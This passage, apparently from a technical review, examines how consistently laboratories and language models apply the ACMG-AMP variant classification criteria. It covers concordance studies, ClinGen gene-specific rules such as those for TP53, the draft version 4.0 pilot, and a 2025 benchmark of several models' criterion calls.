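*Variant Classification Concordance using the ACMG-AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines* (Amendola, Muenzen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test on 158 variants. Eight laboratories submitted variants they had already classified, and two other laboratories independently classified each one under the guideline. All three labels matched for 86 variants (54%). For 17 variants (11%), the disagreement could have changed the clinical advice, because at least one laboratory chose pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another did not.

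The laboratories then reviewed 54 of the 72 disputed variants and agreed on 32. The paper reports 84% agreement after review (118 of 140 variants), which leaves out the 18 disputed variants that nobody reviewed. If those 18 count as unresolved, the rate is 75%.

The rise from 34% to 54% suggests that practice and clearer guidance helped, but the two sets of variants were different. All the 2020 variants came from genes that are better studied than most. These genes are on an ACMG list of genes linked to conditions serious and treatable enough that laboratories look for them whatever the original reason for the test.

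Another laboratory assigned a label of uncertain significance to 63% of variants submitted as likely pathogenic, compared with 21% of those submitted as pathogenic. This difference would be expected under the point system, because a likely pathogenic variant with 6 points becomes uncertain if a second laboratory rejects a single supporting criterion.

Harrison and colleagues compared labels that four clinical laboratories had submitted to ClinVar from their routine work. The comparison covered 6,169 variants, each classified by at least two of the laboratories. The labels were identical for 62.3% of the variants, and for another 26.0% they differed only in whether they included the word "likely". Ignoring that difference, the laboratories agreed on 97.0% of variants expected to destroy the gene's function, but on only 84.6% of missense variants.

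The table compares the three studies. The figures of 22% and 4.4% for differences that could affect care come from the review by Lin and colleagues.

| Study | Laboratories per variant | Identical labels | Differences that could affect care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine laboratories, 2016 | 3 or 9 | 34%, then 71% after discussion | 22%, then 5% |
| Four laboratories in ClinVar, 2017 | 2 to 4 | 62% at first | 3.5%, then 2% |
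| The 2020 repeat | 3 | 54%, then 84% after review | 11%, then 4.4% |

Other publications have misquoted these rates. Lin and colleagues give the 2020 disagreement rate as 16%, which is the rate after review; the initial rate was 46%. Between the two studies, disagreement fell from 66% to 46% before discussion and from 29% to 16% after it. Harrison and colleagues count 43 of the 99 variants in the 2016 study as discordant, but they use a different measure that ignores disagreements about "likely".

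*A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms* (Mitev, 2026) contains a more serious mistake. It gives 66% as the rate of agreement in 2016, but that was the rate of disagreement. Mitev also attributes agreement of 72% to 76% to Harrison and colleagues, whose own figures are 62.3% for identical labels and 88.3% when "likely" is ignored. Mitev then uses 54% to 76% as the normal range for laboratories and reports that a commercial program's results fall within it. With the correct figures, the range is 34% to 62%. Even the corrected range is a poor comparison, because Mitev compared the program with one laboratory, while the 34% and 54% rates required at least three laboratories to match.

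A written rulebook can improve agreement, despite the 2016 result. *Adaptation of ACMG-ClinGen Technical Standards for Copy Number Variant Interpretation Concordance* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested a related rulebook for copy number variants, which are stretches of DNA that a person has too many or too few copies of. Nine Chinese laboratories classified 234 variants, first by their previous methods and then with the rulebook's points. Full agreement rose from 18% to 76%. These laboratories had more room to improve than those in the 2016 study because they started from much lower agreement. They also used a scoring system, whereas the 2015 guideline uses a table of combinations.

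### Different or outdated evidence

Harrison and colleagues also measured how often laboratories disagree because they have different information. The four laboratories in the study had 724 variants whose labels differed by more than the word "likely". They selected 242 of these, shared their internal data, reclassified the variants under the guideline and discussed any they still disagreed on. This resolved 211 of the 242 (87%). The rate may not hold for the other 482, because the laboratories gave priority to differences that could affect care and to particular diseases.

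For 100 of the resolved variants, the laboratories recorded why they had disagreed in the first place:

| Reason for the original difference | Share of the 100 variants |
|---|---|
| One label was old, and reassessment under current criteria changed it | 36% |
| One laboratory had internal data that the other lacked | 33% |
| A laboratory had already changed its label but not updated ClinVar | 17% |
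| The laboratories used or weighed public data differently | 14% |

More than half of these differences (36% + 17%) existed only because a label was out of date. The internal data, which readers of the published literature could not have found, included how a variant had passed through a family, how often the laboratory had seen it in patients, and whether it occurred together with another disease-causing variant.

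An auditor who scores a language model against ClinVar labels will run into both problems. If the model uses current population data and the laboratory classified the variant before those data existed, the model may be marked wrong even though it is right. If the laboratory relied on an unpublished family study, the model cannot reproduce the label from the evidence it has. The auditor learns nothing from either case about how the model applies the criteria.

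The remaining 31 variants are more informative about the rulebook itself, because the laboratories still disagreed about which criteria the data met after they had the same data and had discussed the variants. Evidence about the gene's function, including laboratory experiments (PS3 and BS3) and location in a critical part of the protein (PM1), contributed to 48% of these disputes, and population data to 45%.

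### Misread criteria

Some disagreements arise because a user applies a criterion in a way its text rules out. PS1, for example, applies when a different DNA change with the same effect on the protein is already known to cause disease. Amendola and colleagues had to clarify that the known variant cannot be the one under assessment. A laboratory that counts the variant itself as the known one is using an earlier opinion about the variant as evidence for the same opinion. The same group also specified that PM4, which covers changes in a protein's length, does not apply to early stop signals.

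The best evidence on how common such mistakes are, and whether training corrects them, comes from China's National Center for Clinical Laboratories (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*). The center sent the same five patients' sequencing data and symptoms to 53 laboratories, 49 of which returned usable results. The laboratories had to find the variants responsible, classify them and list the criteria they had used. The center then ran a training course with workshops, followed by months of online lectures, and sent out five new cases.

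The organisers counted two types of error: leaving out a criterion that should have applied, and using one that should not have. The table lists the criteria for which they report a rate in both rounds.

| Criterion | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP1 (the variant tracks the disease in a family) | Left out | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| PP4 (the symptoms fit the gene closely) | Left out or used inconsistently | 42.9% | 30.6% |
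| PS4 (more common in patients than in other people) | Left out | 34.1% | 4.9% |
| PM3 (a pathogenic variant on the other copy) | Left out | 32.1% | 18.0% |
| PP5 (a reputable source calls the variant pathogenic) | Wrongly used | 32.9% | 0% |
| PS1 (same protein change as a known pathogenic variant) | Wrongly used | 19.2% | 0% |
| PP3 (computer programs predict damage) | Wrongly used | 19.2% | 11.4% |

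The errors that disappeared were ones a clear instruction could settle. Some laboratories had made the mistake described above, using PS1 because someone had reported the same variant before. PP5 needed even less explanation because laboratories only had to stop using it. The error rate remained high for PP4, which requires judging how closely a patient's symptoms fit a gene. Laboratories also remained unsure how to use PM1.

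Training probably caused part of the improvement, but the survey cannot show how much, because the second round used different patients and variants and there was no untrained group for comparison. The error rates also depend on the organisers' view of which criteria applied. After training, they counted 11.1% of PVS1 calls as wrong and attributed this to a variant in *SRCAP*, a gene in which it is hard to establish how mutations cause disease. Another expert panel might have accepted some of those calls.

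Laboratories that used the criteria correctly still did not always agree on the label. In the second round, only three of the eight variants received consistent classifications, although every laboratory's listed criteria now supported its label. In the first round, the laboratory's own criteria did not support the label in 11 of 335 assessments (3.3%). Recomputing the total would have caught those 11 errors, but not the much more common errors in how laboratories applied individual criteria.

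### Vague criteria

In other cases the text does not settle the question, so two careful readers can disagree without either making a mistake. PP3 in its original form applies when several lines of computational evidence predict damage, but the guideline does not list which programs to use or say how many must agree. Lin and colleagues found that some studies required three out of three programs to predict damage, while others required four out of six. If four of six programs predict that a variant is harmful, the second rule allows PP3, but the first does not if its three programs include either of the two that disagree. Amendola and colleagues recommended a third rule, that all the lines of evidence should agree.

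BP1 counts against a missense variant in a gene where disease-causing variants primarily cut the protein short. According to Lin and colleagues, readers have taken words like "primarily" to mean anything from more than half to more than 90%. Amendola and colleagues suggested a threshold of 90%. If 70% of a gene's known pathogenic variants cut the protein short, a missense variant in that gene would meet BP1 under a threshold of half but not under one of 90%.

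Lin and colleagues report that the laboratories in the 2016 test applied 27 of the 28 criteria differently at least some of the time. They disagreed most often about PP4 and least often about PVS1. PP4 requires symptoms "highly specific" to a disease, and no number or test defines that phrase. Users can read most of what PVS1 requires from the sequence, but they still have to decide whether loss of function causes the disease.

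PS3 has a similar weakness, because it requires "well-established" experiments and laboratories set different standards for them. Harrison's four laboratories disagreed about PS3 for seven of the 24 variants on which they still had differences that could affect care, and about PP5 for eight. ClinGen has since recommended that laboratories stop using PP5 and its benign counterpart, BP6, which removes that source of disagreement. Laboratories cannot drop experimental evidence in the same way, so PS3 needs a more exact definition.

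An AI system has misapplied the rulebook if the text allows only one answer and the system gives another. When a criterion is vague enough to allow several readings, the auditor can only report that the system chose one of them and check whether it uses the same reading in the next case.

### Professional judgement

Laboratories also differ in how they use their freedom to change a criterion's strength. In the 2016 study, they lowered PVS1 from very strong four times, and lowered PS3 and BS1 three times each. The article first printed PS2 instead of PS3, an error that Amendola and colleagues later corrected. The error replaced laboratory experiments (PS3) with mutations that neither parent carries (PS2), and an auditor who read only the codes would have missed it.

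Changing a criterion's strength is harder than applying its default. In the first round of the Chinese survey, only three laboratories raised and lowered strengths correctly. Amendola and colleagues suggest that a change is reasonable in some cases, for example reducing PS3 when an experiment has only a weak link to the patient's symptoms, or reducing PM3 to supporting when nobody has confirmed that the two variants are on different copies of the gene.

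Laboratories can also have different policies for variants with little evidence either way. Lin and colleagues describe a 2016 comparison between the Emory genetics laboratory and four others that left 166 disagreements unresolved. Of these, 72 concerned changes that don't alter the protein's sequence or that lie in introns, the parts of a gene cut out of its RNA. Some laboratories treat such a variant as benign unless something suggests harm, while others label it uncertain until they have substantial evidence. Discussing the individual variant further will not resolve this, because the laboratories disagree about where the burden of proof lies.

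Another 30 of the unresolved disagreements concerned *TTN*, a gene that can cause heart muscle disease. Variants that cut its protein short are more common in the general population than the disease is, so the standard criteria fit poorly. Each laboratory had written its own protocol. A model that applied the 2015 criteria literally to *TTN* would conform to the rulebook but could disagree with every specialist.

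Expertise in a disease may also make differences easier to settle. Harrison and colleagues resolved 74 of 77 differences that could affect care in genes for heart and circulatory disease, but only 17 of 32 in genes for hereditary cancer. They concluded that the cancer genes in particular needed more exact criteria.

### Sorting a program's disagreements

A program can disagree with a laboratory for any of these reasons, and a simple error rate counts every disagreement against the program. Mitev proposes that a reviewer investigate each disagreement and assign it to one of six categories, only one of which counts as a defect in the software.

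| Category | What it covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifier defect | The output breaks the guideline or a ClinGen specification | Fix the software and recheck earlier cases |
| 2. Validated design behaviour | A documented safeguard worked as its designers intended | None |
| 3. Feature gap | Several missing features together kept the variant below likely pathogenic | Add them to the development plan |
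| 4. Dependence on manual criteria | The label needs evidence, such as family data, that the input file does not contain | Long-term development |
| 5. Agreement with a strong reference | Both sides reached the same well-supported label, often through different criteria | None |
| 6. Upstream failure | The variant was missing from the file the program received | Inform the supplier of the file |

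Mitev founded and solely owns Helena Bioinformatics, which developed the program used in the demonstration. Mitev therefore stands to benefit from a scheme in which five of six categories clear the program. Mitev discloses this interest and presents the work as a demonstration of the method, not as proof that the program is accurate.

The demonstration did find that the program wrongly applied BP2 regardless of the type of inheritance. BP2 counts as benign evidence when the patient's other copy of the gene carries a pathogenic variant, but only for a dominant disease that such a variant always causes. In a recessive disease, the same observation can support pathogenicity under PM3, so the program was counting evidence in the wrong direction. Mitev reported this as a defect whether or not it had changed a label, which is the right approach for a criterion-level audit.

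The largest set of cases shows why an outside reviewer is needed. Mitev re-examined 32 disagreements about pathogenicity and found no defects. In a recurring pattern, the comparison laboratory had called a variant in a recessive gene pathogenic, while the program called it uncertain because the patient had no qualifying second variant. Mitev attributes this to a safeguard, which falls under category 2, and argues that the evidence in such cases satisfies no combination for likely pathogenic.

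The 2015 guideline gives that argument little support. PVS1 does not require a second variant in the patient, and the guideline's example of where it applies, *CFTR*, is the gene for a recessive disease. PVS1 and a moderate PM2 therefore make a variant likely pathogenic even if the patient is only a carrier, so an independent reviewer might have put some of these cases in category 1. Mitev accepts that an outside adjudicator would have to settle them.

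Two rules in the scheme limit how easily a developer can explain away disagreements. If strong independent evidence, such as an expert panel's classification, supports the other side, the reviewer must flag the case for possible correction. If the same missing feature causes disagreements at the same rate in three or more sets of cases, it counts as a defect. Mitev wrote these rules for future use and did not apply them to the demonstration.

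The scheme needs some changes before it can serve as an audit of rule conformity. Category 5 requires no action when two sides reach the same label through different criteria, but a criterion-level audit is meant to find those differences. The scheme also lacks categories for a criterion too vague to settle the case and for a mistake by the comparison laboratory. Nobody has yet tested whether independent reviewers would assign the same disagreements to the same categories. Mitev recommends that at least two reviewers categorize the disagreements without seeing each other's answers, and that they report Cohen's kappa.

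### Choosing reference calls for an audit

Disagreement between experts limits what an auditor can learn by comparing an AI system with one of them. Suppose an expert makes the correct call on a criterion in 80% of cases. A model that is always correct will agree with the expert in only 80% of cases, so an auditor who uses the expert's calls as reference labels will conclude that the model is wrong in 20% of them. A second expert who is also correct in 80% of cases, and errs independently of the first, will agree with the first in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

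If two experts agree 68% of the time, a model that agrees with the first expert 70% of the time is about as close to that expert as the second expert is. The same 70% would be a poor result if the experts agreed 95% of the time. The auditor has to compare the model with the experts on the same cases, using the same evidence and the same measure. The comparison should also cover each criterion separately, because experts agree much more readily about PVS1 than about PP4.

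High agreement can also mislead. If a model and a laboratory both apply PS1 to a variant because someone has reported it before, they will agree and both be wrong. For this reason, Mitev treats a single laboratory's label only as a comparison and never as the truth, and ranks classifications by ClinGen's expert panels highest among reference sources.

Expert panels are the main answer to the objection that human disagreement makes a criterion-level audit impossible. If three experts are each correct 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority will be correct in about 90% of cases. Discussion can improve on a vote, because one expert may know of a paper or rule that the others missed. Discussion settled most of the differences in Harrison's study and more than half of those reviewed in 2020.

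Written specifications help panels too. *Harmonizing variant classification for return of results in the All of Us* describes 54 variants that laboratories classified differently, in ways that would have affected what a US research programme reported to participants. The laboratories resolved all 54 through discussion and repeated reassessment, and gene-specific rules from ClinGen's panels contributed in 18 cases. Only five genes on the ACMG list had such rules at the time.

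Giving every assessor the same fixed evidence packet removes differences in internal data, search methods and database versions, which explained a large share of the disagreements that Harrison and colleagues resolved. The organisers of the version 4.0 pilot likewise supplied the evidence to their curators. If a model and an expert make different calls from the same packet, they must have read or weighed the evidence differently. However, an audit that uses packets cannot test whether the model would have found the evidence by itself.

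Panels and packets make the reference more reliable, but not certain. Harrison's laboratories still disagreed on 31 variants after they all had the same data. If every member of a panel misreads a criterion in the same way, a vote will confirm the mistake. Consensus can also favour the cautious answer. Of the 92 resolved differences that could affect care, 68 ended as uncertain significance. That may be the right label for the evidence, but the variant's effect remains unknown. Caleshu and Ashley write that laboratories should aim for classifications that are correct as well as agreed.

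Harrison and colleagues estimated one to two hours per variant for each laboratory, so three laboratories would need 300 to 600 hours to prepare reference answers for 100 variants. An auditor can reduce this time by using the panel only for the criteria that a program cannot settle.

The experts should record their judgments separately before discussing them, and the auditor should keep those first judgments. The human agreement rate can only be calculated from them, because the final consensus doesn't show where the experts first disagreed. They also show which criteria the experts found difficult. If the experts still disagree about a criterion after discussion, the auditor should report the model's judgment on it separately and not score it as right or wrong.

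## Rewriting criteria so that their application can be checked

If experts still disagree about a criterion after discussing it, the wording may be the problem. A panel can replace a vague phrase with a number, a named program or a series of steps, and an auditor can then compare each call with the new text. ClinGen's expert panels publish such specifications in an online registry, which shows the 2015 wording of each criterion beside the panel's own. The specification for *TP53*, the gene behind an inherited cancer risk called Li-Fraumeni syndrome, uses all three methods.

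### A frequency threshold

Version 2.3 of ClinGen's *TP53* specification sets the frequency limit for PM2, the rarity criterion, at 0.00003 (3 in 100,000 gene copies) in gnomAD, a large public database, or a similar source. If an ancestry group has more than one copy of the variant, the frequency in that group must be below 0.00004. Curators, who classify the variants, ignore groups descended from a few founders, such as Finns and Ashkenazi Jews.

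Blood cells can acquire *TP53* mutations during life, so some people in the database appear to have inherited a variant when they did not. The panel's procedure therefore also has the curator recount any variant that narrowly fails PM2, using only people in whom more than 35% of the sequence reads show the variant.

An auditor can recompute calls like these. In one public record, ClinGen applied BS1, which counts as evidence that a variant is benign if it is too common for the disease, to a *TP53* variant. The variant's frequency in people of African ancestry is 0.0003446, above the panel's threshold of 0.0003, so the call is correct. The record also gives the versions of the database and the rules, and lists three strong benign criteria and one moderate one, which add up to the stated total of −14.

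It is harder to check the threshold itself. According to *Assessing Allele Frequency Information*, 37 of 39 panels used a calculator that estimates how common a disease-causing variant could plausibly be. For a dominant disease, the formula is

highest plausible frequency = prevalence × share of cases due to the gene × share of those due to one variant / (2 × penetrance)

Penetrance is the proportion of carriers who develop the disease, and the 2 accounts for each person having two copies of the gene. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, the gene causes half the cases, no single variant causes more than a tenth of those cases, and half of all carriers develop the disease. The highest plausible frequency for a variant that causes the disease is then 0.000005.

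Over a third of the panels had to estimate some of these inputs from indirect data. The panel for malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics, used a penetrance of 1% because it had no precise figure. A penetrance of 10% would have made the threshold ten times lower. An auditor can therefore confirm that a call follows the threshold without knowing whether the threshold is right.

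### A named program and a cut-off

Under the original PP3, laboratories chose their own prediction programs. The *TP53* panel compared how well programs performed on this gene and chose two, Align-GVGD and BayesDel. Align-GVGD grades a protein change from C0 to C65 by how far it departs from what other species have at that position. BayesDel combines several predictions into one score.

A missense variant with a BayesDel score of at least 0.16 earns PP3 at moderate strength if its grade is C65, and at supporting strength if its grade is from C25 to C55. A variant with a grade of C65 and a score of 0.15 does not earn PP3 under this rule, however many other programs predict damage. The panel has a separate rule for variants that may disrupt RNA splicing.

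Whether a criterion needs judgement depends partly on the gene. For a gene as well studied as *TP53*, a curator can apply even PS3, the criterion for laboratory experiments, partly by looking up numbers. One research group measured the activity of *TP53* variants in yeast, and another tested them in human cells. PS3 applies at strong strength if a variant keeps no more than 20% of normal activity in the yeast data and a second test also shows loss of function. Most genes have no such data, so a curator has to find individual experiments and judge their quality.

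### A decision tree

The 2015 text of PVS1 comes with warnings, such as to "use caution" with variants near the end of a gene. Laner's slides point out that such caveats come with no instructions on how to assess them or what to do about them. A decision tree turns each warning into a step that leads to a particular strength. ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, notes by the developers of a program for classifying variants, outlines the steps in an early draft of the guideline's successor:

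1. Check whether the cell will destroy the gene's message. It usually does so when a stop signal comes early, but not when the signal lies in the last exon or within about 50 letters of the end of the exon before it. Exons are the parts of a gene that remain in the message.
2. Look for another place where the cell could start making the protein.
3. Check whether the medically relevant versions of the message include the affected exon.
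4. If the message will survive, check whether the lost stretch contains a critical part of the protein.
5. Look for known pathogenic variants in the same exon that have the same effect.

The user must also establish that loss of function causes the disease. *The hospital Israelita Albert Einstein standards for constitutional sequence variants classification* makes this step more exact by having users first consult a ClinGen score for the gene. If the gene has no score, they turn to other sources, including a statistical measure of how rarely disabling variants occur in the general population, with a cut-off of 0.9.

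A general decision tree still leaves users to decide which parts of a protein are critical. The *TP53* panel defines them by position; for example, the DNA-binding part runs from amino acid 100 to 292. The panel also limits which criteria a curator may combine. A curator may not use PP3 with PVS1, or PS3 with full-strength PVS1. If PVS1 is only strong, PS3 drops to moderate. A program can enforce all three rules, which would catch some of the double counting that a simple points calculator misses.

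### A criterion that still needs judgement

The *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity* replaces the undefined phrase "highly specific" in PP4, the criterion on symptoms, with a calculation based on diagnostic yield. Diagnostic yield is the proportion of patients with the same clinical picture in whom testing finds a pathogenic variant in the gene. A yield of 19.1% is worth 1 point, 50.6% 3 points and 81.6% 5 points.

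Symptoms and family data together can add at most 5 points to a variant's score, one fewer than it needs to be classified as likely pathogenic. The cap exists because this evidence implicates a gene, and a harmless variant may lie close to the true cause. For example, geneticists presumed that one *CFTR* variant was pathogenic, but later found that it was benign and tended to occur on the same copy of the gene as the variant that caused the disease.

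*Reassessment of variants of uncertain significance in tumor suppressor genes* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) applied the new calculation to 101 uncertain variants, and 31 became likely pathogenic. One patient had kidney cancer and benign skin tumours typical of a syndrome caused by *FH*. His variant previously had 4 points, one each for PM2, PP1, PP3 and PP4. Testing finds a pathogenic *FH* variant in 90% of such patients, so PP4 alone was now worth 5 points. PP1 no longer counted because no other gene causes this picture, so the family data added nothing. The new total was 7. This example shows how much PP4 can affect a total, but the new labels are not independent evidence that the variants cause disease.

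An auditor can check the conversion from yield to points, including whether the yield comes from the right kind of test. For *NF1*, Kim and colleagues gave 4.5 points for DNA sequencing and 5 for RNA sequencing, which finds more of the variants. That leaves whether the patient has the clinical picture to which the yield refers. Of people who meet the formal criteria for Marfan syndrome, 91% to 93% have a causative variant in *FBN1*, enough for the full 5 points. A patient whose only sign is a widened aorta in the chest should receive fewer points or none. The guidance also warns against giving full points to young children, who often have few specific signs, and to patients whom doctors have not fully examined.

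Clinical cut-offs can narrow this judgement. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* describes the *FBN1* panel's cut-off for the width of the aorta, which must be at least two standard deviations above average in people aged 20 or over, and at least three in younger people. But a cut-off only helps if someone recorded the measurement. For example, one sign of *NF1* disease in a child is six or more pale brown skin spots, each over 5 mm wide. If the doctor wrote only "multiple spots", neither a model nor an auditor can tell whether the child meets that criterion.

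Adding grades does not necessarily help either. When a patient has a variant that neither parent carries, ClinGen grades the specificity of the patient's symptoms on four levels. *Phenotypic compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification* argues that the middle two overlap in practice. They differ only in whether many genes can cause the symptoms, which is nearly always true of nonspecific symptoms.

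The table shows how the work divides for several criteria. The first six rows follow the *TP53* specification, and the last follows the general guidance on PP4.

| Criterion | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| PM2 (rarity) | The frequency against the threshold | Whether another database suits this variant better |
| PM1 (location) | Whether the variant is at one of six listed positions, or how often the same change occurs in tumours | Very little |
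| PP3 (computer prediction) | Two scores against their cut-offs | Very little |
| PS3 (experiments) | The large published datasets | The quality of smaller experiments |
| PVS1 (loss of function) | The variant's position and the path through the tree | How far experiments on the message show that it is abnormal |
| PS4 (patients with the variant) | The sum of half a point or one point per patient | Whether each patient's history meets the clinical criteria |
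| PP4 (symptoms) | The conversion of yield to points | Whether the patient has the typical picture |

Illumina's *New in Emedgene v100.39.0* (2025) describes a commercial software module that scores criteria automatically, displays ClinGen's gene-specific rules and alerts the user when a variant needs custom curation.

### The draft of version 4.0

Version 4.0, which ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are preparing together, would bring points and flow diagrams to all genes. New codes describe the type of evidence and carry the points with them. In the early draft that ELLA summarises, POP_FRQ_-3 means that population frequency contributes −3 points. The user compares the variant's frequency with the frequency expected of a disease-causing variant:

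| Variant's frequency | Points |
|---|---|
| Consistent with known pathogenic variants in the gene | 0 |
| 1 to less than 3 times the expected frequency | −1 |
| 3 to less than 10 times | −3 |
| 10 times or more | −6 |

In this draft, rarity alone no longer earns points. That could affect many variants, since *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* found that 747 of 1,813 likely pathogenic variants became uncertain when PM2's points were removed. Version 4.0 may have a different effect because it also changes other weights.

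The points are in nested groups, each with a maximum that limits how much overlapping observations can add. ClinGen's draft machine-readable format includes a worked example for a variant linked to hearing loss. Observations of patients with the variant score 2.5 and 3.0, but the maximum for that group reduces their total from 5.5 to 5. Another 4 points for how specifically the disease points to this gene bring the evidence from patients to 9, and 7 points from laboratory data bring the total to 16. The draft's diagram shows the 4 points as a separate group beside the 9, which already includes them, so a program that added the groups as drawn would count them twice and get 20. The variant is pathogenic with either total, but the same mistake could change the classification of a variant near a boundary.

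The format can store the rule that produced each score and the raw data behind it, such as the observed frequency and the threshold. An auditor could then rerun the calculation without searching through a written explanation. ClinGen's *Under Construction* page describes the project as being at an early design stage.

Version 4.0 is also late. ELLA's developers expected it in 2024. The pilot's organisers planned to open the third phase in March 2026, but it began on 14 July, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). That log lists no final release in its entries up to 24 July, and the ClinGen calculator carries a notice that the standard is a draft and the tool is not for clinical use.

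The developers were still changing the scoring in July. On 16 July they dropped a rule called "round to zero", and a week later they added a cap for evidence about how the cell assembles the message. Such details can matter to an auditor, because a total of −0.5 counts as uncertain if a program rounds it to 0 but as likely benign if it rounds down to −1.

### The 2026 pilot

The best test of the draft so far is *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, which its organisers presented in March 2026. They chose 30 variants to test particular parts of the rules and gave every curator the same evidence packet. Each variant received about 26 classifications. The organisers first measured agreement on three levels: pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign. Agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30 variants.

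One of the two exceptions was an early stop signal in an exon of doubtful relevance, with 86.2% agreement. The other was an in-frame deletion, which removes part of a protein but leaves the rest of its sequence intact. Of 26 curators, 16 (61.5%) called it likely pathogenic and 10 called it uncertain. When the organisers divided "uncertain" into high, middle and low, three of the four variants with the lowest agreement were large in-frame deletions.

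An earlier abstract on the first 20 variants explains a similar split over a deletion of two exons. Curators disagreed about whether pathogenic missense variants in the deleted stretch showed that it was critical to the protein. They also disagreed about how much weight to give patients with the deletion when it was more common than a pathogenic variant should be. The flow diagram led them to the relevant questions but did not include instructions for answering them.

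In the pilot, the only evidence for one missense variant was a computer prediction that it was benign, worth −1 point. All 26 curators labelled the variant likely benign, as the rules require, but 42.3% of them said they disagreed with that label. If a language model labelled this variant uncertain, an audit of rule conformity would correctly count an error, even though many of the curators might prefer the model's answer.

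For a variant that disrupts how the cell assembles messenger RNA, 22 curators classified the variant as pathogenic, five as likely pathogenic and one as uncertain. None disagreed with their own label, so an auditor who asked each curator only whether the result seemed right would have missed these differences.

The pilot's 90% is not directly comparable with the 34% and 54% from the earlier tests. The pilot figure is a share of curators, on three levels, while the earlier figures are the shares of variants on which every laboratory chose the same one of five labels before discussion. In the pilot, all the curators chose the same one of the five labels for only 12 of the 30 variants, or 40%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones either, because 26 people are much less likely than three to be unanimous.

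The pilot also held the evidence fixed, so curators would have to classify the same variants from the same packets under both versions to measure the effect of the new rules alone. The published results cover only labels, so they do not show how often curators reached the same label through different criterion calls.

### The cost of exact rules

Exact rules have to differ between genes, so there are many more of them. By January 2026, 39 panels had published specifications. Their thresholds for PM2 range from 0.001 for *GAA*, a gene for a muscle disease, to about 0.00000014 for the immune gene *CTLA4*, which is roughly 7,000 times lower. New specifications keep appearing, such as those for seven genes in *The ClinGen Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease Variant Curation Expert Panel* (Jacovas, Zelnick and colleagues, 2026). In the UK, ACGS (2024) adds its own notes on how to use the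 criteria. An auditor therefore has to find the right document before checking any call.

The rules also go out of date. *Reclassification of VUS Using ACMG/AMP Criteria Adapted for Sarcomeric Genes* compares the 2018 and 2024 specifications for *MYH7*, a heart muscle gene, and finds that nine criteria changed. Under the 2018 version, a laboratory could apply PS4 by counting patients with the variant. The 2024 version requires a statistical comparison with healthy people, in which the lower end of the confidence interval for the odds ratio must be at least 5. One variant could become likely pathogenic based on the patient count, but it doesn't meet the 2024 requirement for PS4 because its lower bound is 3.1.

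Scoring notes from the Broad Institute show that version 1.4.0 of the *TP53* criteria still required a variant to be absent to meet PM2. A variant with a frequency of 0.00001 therefore fails PM2 under that version but can meet it under version 2.3. A language model that learned the older rule from its training data could apply it perfectly and still give the wrong answer today.

A sharp threshold can also give nearly identical variants very different totals. The *TP53* panel allows PS4 only if the variant meets PM2. Suppose four unrelated patients with classic Li-Fraumeni syndrome carry a variant with a frequency of 0.000029. It earns 1 point for PM2 and 4 for PS4. At a frequency of 0.000031 it would earn neither, unless the recount for blood-cell mutations brought it back below the limit. An audit would show that both totals follow the rules, even though the evidence that the variant causes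 disease is almost the same in each case.

Experts sometimes need to depart from a rule, and exact rules make a departure look like a mistake. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* found three variants that the hearing-loss panel had classified as pathogenic although they met BA1, a criterion that should be enough by itself to classify a variant as benign. A program that enforced BA1 would report three errors. The panel may have had good reasons, since a variant that causes a recessive disease can be common among healthy carriers, but its official documents did not state them.

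ClinGen's draft format offers a possible solution, although its designers have not settled the details. It can store both the score that the rules produce and the final score after a user edits it. With both scores and a written reason for the change, an auditor could check the calculation separately from the decision to override it.

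## How well language models make the individual criterion calls

Exact wording lets an auditor check a call, but a language model can still get the call wrong. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, the better models were good at comparing a number with a well-known threshold and at telling whether an experiment showed damage, but much worse at judging whether evidence was sufficient and how strongly it should count. Some of the low scores come from faults in the tests.

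### Five criteria with the numbers supplied

In December 2025, Basharat and colleagues published a test of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 missense variants, 20 for each of the five labels. For each variant, the model received the name of the protein change, the variant's highest frequency in any population group, and raw scores from several prediction programs. It had to say whether each of five criteria applied, choose a label and give brief reasons. The criteria were PM2 (rarity), PP3 (computer predictions), PS1 (same protein change as a known pathogenic variant), BS1 (too common for the disease) and BA1 (far too common). A program computed the reference answers by applying fixed rules to data from public databases, including, for PS1, classifications by laboratories and expert panels in ClinVar.

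Each model was tested with two versions of the prompt. One contained no information about PS1, so the model had to recall whether anyone had reported the same protein change as pathogenic. The other added a line with the answer, yes or no. The table shows the F1 scores, with a range where the two versions or the two models differed slightly.

| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
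|---|---|---|---|
| BA1 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.02 |
| PM2 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.77 |
| PP3 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.56 |
| BS1 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.02 |
| PS1 without the answer | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| PS1 with the answer | About 1.00 | About 1.00 | 0.08 |

With all the calls pooled, F1 was between 0.78 and 0.88 for Gemini and GPT-4o and about 0.65 for Claude. The labels were much less accurate. Gemini chose the right label about half the time and Claude 21% of the time, which is no better than guessing among five equally common labels. Part of this gap is expected, because a label usually depends on several calls. If a model makes each of five calls correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right for 59% of variants.

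It is less clear which of the two better models, Gemini or GPT-4o, was more accurate. The paper puts Gemini's labels roughly 40% ahead of GPT-4o's, but its breakdown by label implies that GPT-4o got between 48% and 58% right when it had the PS1 line, about the same as Gemini. Gemini's accuracy with the PS1 line also rose by about 13 percentage points when the researchers increased the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. With only 100 variants, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

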